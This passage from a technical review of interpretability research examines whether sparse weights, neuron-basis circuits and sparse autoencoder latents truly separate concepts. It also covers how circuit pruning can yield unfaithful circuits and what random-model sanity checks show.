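A node can fail this test without mixing concepts. For example, one node in the bracket circuit takes one value outside a list, another inside a flat list and a third inside a nested list. A node that mixes concepts can also pass, if it fires equally strongly on two unrelated things. The test therefore measures how simple a node's activity is, which is only part of separating concepts.

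### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's July 2026 study of single weights doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. A language model wrote 100 candidate functions to predict where each weight matters, and the researchers kept the best one. With so many attempts, some functions will fit by luck. The last column below repeats the rates given earlier, which come from the strictest test. The other two columns show how much luck can add to those rates.

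| Model | Text used to write the functions | One new sample | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, the success rate of Drori's sparse model is only 1.6 times that of the dense model with the same architecture. Across ten new samples, the ratio is more than six, so most of the dense models' apparent successes were luck. When the text changed, an estimated 85% to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia. The paper's abstract reports that 12% to 31% of the weights in sparse models are explained, but the strictest test supports 10% to 15%.

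These percentages depend on the method as well as the model. Using a different language model to write the functions changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions also need enough context. For one weight in the quote circuit, no function of the current token alone worked, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the functions could also use the preceding tokens, the score rose from −0.98 to 0.83, above the 0.75 needed to pass.

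The size of a weight's effect also matters. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed reliably. Dense models have very few weights with an effect that large.

For someone trying to understand a whole model, the number of unexplained weights matters more than the percentage that have a reliable explanation. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero. If that holds in its MLPs, 200 of every 10,000 MLP weights are non-zero, and about 19 of those have a reliable explanation. In the dense model, all 10,000 are non-zero, and about 150 have a reliable explanation. The dense model has more explained weights, but it leaves about 9,850 unexplained, compared with about 181 in the sparse model. Most of the sparse model's advantage comes from having fewer non-zero weights.

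A neuron with well-explained weights can still have more than one meaning. One neuron in Drori's sparse model fires on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 of its 86 non-zero input weights that have the largest effects. Six raise the neuron's activation on speech verbs. Three lower it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to punctuation and three to more specific words or phrases. Not all of the 20 passed the test individually.

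Many of this neuron's weights plausibly serve a single purpose, since lowering the activation on "thought" helps distinguish speaking from thinking. But a neuron with six weights for speech verbs and six for numbers could pass the test equally well, because each weight is tested separately. Passing is therefore good evidence that connections in sparse models have specific functions, but weaker evidence that the units they connect stand for separate concepts.

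### Ordinary neurons as a comparison

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., ICML 2026) claims that MLP neurons in an ordinary language model give circuits as small as those from SAE latents, with no extra training. This challenges an assumption behind both objectives, that a dense model's own neurons are a poor basis for circuits.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong baseline. Researchers often compared SAE latents with the channels of an MLP's output, after the second weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before this mixing. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual neurons during training, but not with output channels.

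The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and tested whether it matched verbs to their subjects. After "The parents", for example, it should prefer "are" to "is". The prompts covered four types of sentence, including some with a second noun between subject and verb. For each type, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They ranked the units by estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb, kept the top k as the circuit, and set the rest to their average activations. A perfect circuit preserves the whole preference by itself, and the model has no preference once that circuit is removed.

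Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP output channels. With units ranked by integrated gradients, which averages a unit's gradient over several steps between two activation values, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Switching to RelP, which needs only one backward pass, closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores.

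RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers, set to their values on the current input, and multiplies the change in each unit's activation by its slope in this simplified network. It also halves the slopes wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Suppose a neuron computes 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying each factor by its slope gives 6 each, or 12 in total, twice the output. Halving the slopes gives 3 each, for a total of 6. The simplified network is used only for ranking, and the final scores come from the original model.

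The comparison was fairly generous to SAEs because Arora and colleagues let SAE circuits include the reconstruction error as a node, which can stand for everything the SAE failed to capture. But the SAEs had only eight times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and all the circuits concerned one kind of grammar. The researchers report that tests on two Gemma 2 models support the same conclusion.

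"Sparse" here refers only to the number of nodes, because the connections between them are far from sparse. The researchers started with the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the model's preference. Circuit sparsity is supposed to solve this problem, which remains even when the number of nodes is small.

A small circuit also doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. The neuron described at the start fires on HTTP requests and three unrelated kinds of text, but it would seem to detect only HTTP requests if a test used nothing else. Subject-verb prompts are similarly narrow, so they are unlikely to reveal a neuron's other meanings.

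The second experiment in the paper suggests that neurons can be both useful and imprecise. Arora and colleagues asked a chat-trained version of Llama to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. After leaving out 12 neurons by hand, they found 257 with a large effect and chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

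One neuron in the "say a capital" group worked across most of a set of 50 such questions. Changing its activation alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital. However, according to its automatic description, one neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group mentions words ending in "un". The groups make sense, but researchers assembled them by hand from neurons that don't each match one concept.

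This study weakens the argument that researchers need a learned dictionary to find small sets of important units. It also means that a method for training SAEs or transcoders should have to outperform the original neurons, not just an older dictionary. It provides much less evidence about which objective separates concepts better, because it counts the units in a circuit without testing what else they respond to.

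### Why circuit size can't replace an absorption score

Researchers have repeatedly measured absorption in SAEs trained for feature sparsity, and in one comparison, changes to the training objective cut the rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The main studies of circuit sparsity contain no comparable figures. Gao and colleagues report no absorption or splitting score for their weight-sparse models, and neither do Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim. Farnik and colleagues cite absorption as a reason to look beyond ordinary SAEs, but in their main results they don't test whether the Jacobian penalty reduces it.

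Latents trained with the Jacobian penalty received about the same automatic interpretability scores as those of ordinary SAEs, but a latent can score well on the texts where it fires and still miss absorbed cases. Farnik and colleagues also cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that ordinary SAEs score about as well on models with random weights as on trained ones. The Jacobian penalty increased sparsity more on trained models than on random ones, so it seems to pick up something the model has learned, but it is unknown whether that includes keeping parent and child concepts separate.

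The closest evidence on splitting comes from Bushnaq and colleagues, who found a stable number of subcomponents using parameter decomposition, but that method doesn't train for few connections.

These studies mostly rely on circuit size, which Gao and colleagues call "only a proxy" for interpretability. A circuit can be small despite severe absorption if the prompts are narrow. Suppose a task requires only the general concept of a dog. If every prompt is about a labrador, separate latents need one edge, from the dog latent, and absorbed latents also need one, from the labrador latent. If the prompts cover ten breeds, separate latents still need one edge, but absorbed latents need ten, one for each breed.

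Averaging over tasks can also hide units that mix concepts. Gao and colleagues prune the model separately for each of 20 tasks and average the number of edges. Suppose two unrelated tasks each have a circuit with ten edges. The average is ten whether the circuits use different neurons or the same neurons for different purposes. The 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models therefore shows that tasks need fewer connections on average, but not how many tasks share a unit.

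Mixing two concepts in one neuron can make a circuit smaller. If a task treats both concepts the same way, a single neuron that fires on both needs fewer edges than two separate neurons. A method that rewards small circuits would then favour the mixed neuron, although a different task might need the concepts to be separate.

The absorption test from Chanin and colleagues can also be applied to units other than SAE latents. It requires a concept with known labels, a set of units to search and a way to ablate them, and the classifiers used to detect splitting work on neurons as well as latents. The first-letter task is unsuitable for a small model trained on Python, but the test could instead use hierarchies in code, such as kinds of quote mark or bracket.

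But the result would depend on which units we tested. "Opening quote" would appear split between the two neurons in the quote circuit but whole in the channel they both write to.

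## Whether the circuits found are the ones the model uses

A small circuit with readable nodes can perform a task differently from the full model. Pruning keeps a few nodes that still give the right answers when all the others are switched off, but the full model may use different nodes to produce its answers. A circuit's faithfulness, meaning whether the full model uses it, therefore has to be tested separately.

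### How pruning can produce a false circuit

A circuit can leave out nodes that the model uses, because the effects of deleted nodes can cancel. Suppose three nodes affect a model's preference for "she" over "he". One adds 2, another adds 3 and the last subtracts 3, so the total is 2. If a search deletes the last two nodes together, the total is still 2, and the circuit appears to need only one node. But deleting just the node that adds 3 would change the total to −1, and the model would answer "he".

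There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to keep 10 nodes out of 1,000, so a search for low loss with few nodes has many chances to find a combination that works by accident.

Pruning can also change what the surviving nodes do. Suppose a node adds two signals, one for whether the first name in a sentence is female and one for whether the second is. If pruning fixes the second signal at a constant, the node responds only to the first name. Its weights are unchanged, but anyone who studied the pruned circuit would label it "gender of the first name", which is wrong for the full model.

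### Average values and causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues conclude that their weight-sparse circuits are sufficient and necessary, because a circuit still does its task when every other node is fixed at its average, and the full model does the task badly without the circuit.

These checks rule out many bad circuits, but the one-node circuit above would pass both. On its own, it gives the right answer, with a total of 2. Without it, the other two nodes cancel, leaving a total of 0, which favors no answer. So a circuit can be both sufficient and necessary and still leave out parts that affect the answer.

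A stricter test is causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It has two conditions:

- If an explanation treats two activations of a node as having the same meaning, swapping them shouldn't affect performance. For example, if a positive value in a channel just means "inside a double-quoted string", any positive value the channel normally takes should work equally well.
- If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on ordinary text shouldn't affect performance.

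Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't fully pass. Some tasks meet the first condition, but many don't. The second is stricter than average-value ablation, and in early experiments it was much harder to satisfy, even when the first wasn't required. For example, a node that is 1 on half of all text and −1 on the other half has an average of 0, so average-value ablation tests the circuit only with that node set to 0. If a value of 1 or −1 would make the answer wrong, only the stricter test would reveal it.

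Gao and colleagues still defend fixing nodes at their average values. One objection is that doing this to many nodes can put a model into states it never normally reaches. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes outside it, and that unusual states should harm performance much more often than they help. If so, the method would tend to make circuits look worse than they are.

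This is a good argument for a circuit chosen in advance, but a weaker one for a circuit found by search. The search selects combinations of deletions that improve the score, so it will keep those that help by accident, even if they are rare.

Replacing a node's activation with its average does have an advantage over activation patching, a common alternative that uses the node's value on a paired prompt instead. In one of the Python tasks, paired prompts use the same variable name and differ only in whether the variable is a set or a string. Swapping activations leaves information about the name unchanged, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Patching gave better scores in early experiments, but Gao and colleagues found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

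The best evidence that the full model uses any of these circuits is still the bracket-counting test, in which the explanation of the circuit correctly predicted which new prompts would cause the model to make errors. The choice of ablation cannot explain that result, but the test covers only one circuit.

### Drori's replication

Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks: following a name with the matching pronoun, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and ending a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. These experiments mostly replicated the main result of Gao and colleagues, and the circuits looked interpretable.

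Drori then pruned a circuit for a nonsense task, where the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

This control shows how much the search can achieve when the model has no matching mechanism. The model presumably represents whether a name is male or female, and the search found a way to connect that information to arbitrary words. The nonsense circuit is three times larger, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still small, so small size and high accuracy don't show that the model performs a task in the way the circuit suggests.

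The circuits for the real tasks also differed from the full model. One pronoun circuit uses a single attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes are active almost only on names, so averaging over the whole sentence brings in little else. Someone reading the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend selectively to the name, although the full model does.

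Several nodes behave differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. In the pruned circuit for the question task, one node separates questions from other sentences and lowers the score for a question mark when none is needed. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. In a circuit for the two-name task, another node depends on the gender of the first name only after pruning.

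The most serious failure occurred on new prompts. In the two-name task, the model completes prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right answer is "him". Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these prompts, a circuit can succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second name's gender, but the two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

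The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the time on same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts, because they followed a rule that fitted the pruning data but that the model didn't use.

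Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably fix this case. But a researcher can do that only after thinking of the alternative rule, and a more complicated task could have many such rules. The runs used the same settings and differed only in their random starts and data order, yet they produced circuits that behaved completely differently on new prompts. A researcher who ran the pruning once wouldn't know which kind of circuit they had found.

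Normalisation explains part of the problem. Before a transformer makes its prediction, it rescales the final activation vector to a standard size. Suppose this vector has a component of 2 towards the right answer and 10 in other directions. After rescaling to length one, the useful component is about 0.2. If pruning reduces both components to 1, the useful component after rescaling is about 0.7. The circuit's answer is therefore more confident even though pruning removed half of the original signal.

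Drori prevented this by recording the scaling factors from the full model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Using the recorded factors made the circuits work better on same-gender prompts in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

These results don't apply directly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. Drori chose zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits, but in hindsight thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes.

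Drori also tried to measure faithfulness by counting how many of the model's 20 most important nodes each circuit contained, ranking nodes by how much ablating them raised the task loss. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most tokens and had no obvious meaning, and Drori suspected that they only kept activations in their normal range. If so, leaving them out of an explanation might be reasonable.

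Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is worthwhile. A model can have simple mechanisms even if a particular search misses them. However, the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models came from a similar search, so it is uncertain whether a stricter pruning method would find the same difference.

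### Ablations chosen by an adversary

Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem when they pruned graphs of subcomponents from their parameter decomposition. They argue that a circuit should pass the same test as the decomposition and keep working when any combination of the parts outside it is deleted.

In the three-node example, this rule would keep all three nodes. The nodes that add and subtract 3 can be deleted together but not separately, so each counts as needed.

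The rule also excludes an extreme kind of false explanation. Someone could invent one set of weights for each text in a dataset, chosen to reproduce the model's output on that text exactly, and then add one more set so that they all sum to the original weights. Each text would need only one set, but the sets would have nothing to do with the model's mechanisms. This explanation would pass a test that deletes all the unneeded sets at once, but it would usually fail a test that keeps some of them, because the output would change.

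Bushnaq and colleagues applied their random and adversarial ablations to the sentence "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned for this prediction with and without the adversary, then tested each circuit in three ways.

| Pruning method | Subcomponents kept | "her", others removed | "her", others shrunk at random | "her", adversary chooses |
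|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random or adversarial ablation | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| With both | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit has two paths that are easy to understand. One carries the information that the princess is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. The circuit still works when "princess" is replaced with "lady", but the adversary can make its prediction fail completely using only parts excluded from it as irrelevant.

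Pruning with random ablations alone didn't prevent this. It gave a circuit of 14 subcomponents, whose probability the adversary also reduced to below 0.0005. In the table, random shrinking raises the six-part circuit's probability from 0.895 to 0.969, so a researcher who used only that test would have become more confident in the circuit.

The high probabilities are themselves a reason to doubt the circuits. The model gives "her" a probability of about 0.586, so an accurate account of the model should do the same. The pruning rewarded a high probability for the right word instead of a match with the model, so removing parts that favour other words could improve the score. Gao and colleagues' pruning also rewards correct answers, so it has the same problem.

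However, the six parts correspond almost exactly to the strongest paths in the 150-part circuit. The small circuit omits the rest of the computation, including whatever suppresses other predictions, so its account of why "her" is likely is partly correct but incomplete. Drori's same-gender failures are worse, because those circuits follow a different rule from the model.

A second example shows how ordinary ablation can lead to a wrong conclusion about a layer. The model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after "< u , v". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant attention outputs of one layer from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015, so the layer matters. They then removed the same outputs from a pruned circuit of 158 subcomponents. The probability stayed at about 1 when everything outside the circuit was deleted, as if the layer did nothing. It fell to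 0.021, close to the result in the full model, when the adversary controlled the parts outside the circuit.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects a large share of published work on finding circuits, since most of it doesn't use an adversary. Their evidence comes from a few prompts in one small dense model, and they didn't test weight-sparse circuits. They don't consider the 150-part circuit complete, because the adversary still lowers its prediction from 0.586 to 0.443. That adversary took only four optimisation steps, and a stronger one would probably require a larger circuit. Their work on robustness showed that a strong enough adversary would also start to exploit harmless interference. The method can therefore show that a small circuit leaves something out, but it can't determine the size of the true one.

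### Random controls for features

The same doubts apply to features. Finding thousands of interpretable latents is evidence that they match the model's concepts only if a model that has learned nothing would give worse results.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights, then scored the latents with the same kind of automatic interpretability test that Farnik and colleagues used.

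In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, and measures of reconstruction were broadly similar. In the smallest models, random versions scored lower than trained ones, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues on a one-layer transformer.

A random network can do this well because each token always starts as the same vector, and random layers preserve some of that information. An SAE can then learn a latent that fires on one word, and "fires on this word" is an accurate explanation. To check this, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the explanations then did little better than chance.

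The latents from the trained and random models did differ in kind. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. The control therefore shows that a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation, but the latents from trained models may still be meaningful, and Heap and colleagues say that some of them clearly reflect what the model has learned.

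Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else. In another, they fixed the encoder, which determines what each latent responds to. A softer version let each decoder direction move, but only while its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. They report these results for the restricted SAEs and fully trained ones:

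| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most important here because it uses RAVEL, the benchmark that intervenes on the model, and so seemed better evidence that latents match what the model uses. If SAEs with such restricted directions do equally well, success on RAVEL can't show that training has found the right directions.

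The softer version is less random than it sounds, however. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets the direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to raise its cosine with the concept to about 0.6. The latents in this version can therefore learn a good deal about real concepts, and this version matched ordinary SAEs on interpretability. The results show that the benchmarks don't separate rough directions from accurate ones, which is a weaker claim than that SAEs learn nothing.

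Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7% to 9%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Feature sparsity can therefore find the right features under some conditions, but good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found them.

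Connections between latents distinguish trained models from random ones more clearly. Farnik and colleagues found far fewer large slopes between latents in trained Pythia models than in copies with random weights, and the Jacobian penalty reduced their number by a larger proportion in the trained models.

Even ordinary SAEs had somewhat sparser connections in trained models than in random ones, so the difference can't come entirely from the penalty. The difference suggests that training gives a model some structure in which each feature affects only a few others, and that the penalty helps to find it. Connection sparsity therefore distinguishes trained models from random ones better than interpretability scores, which were often similar for both.

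But the random-model control tests the connections as a group, so it can't show that any particular one is real. The connections could be sparser in the trained model than in the random one even if the SAE merges two concepts or misses an important link. Farnik and colleagues also point out that sparse connections in the model's computation imply a sparse Jacobian, but not the reverse. To confirm a single connection, a researcher would still have to intervene on it in the full model and check for the predicted change.
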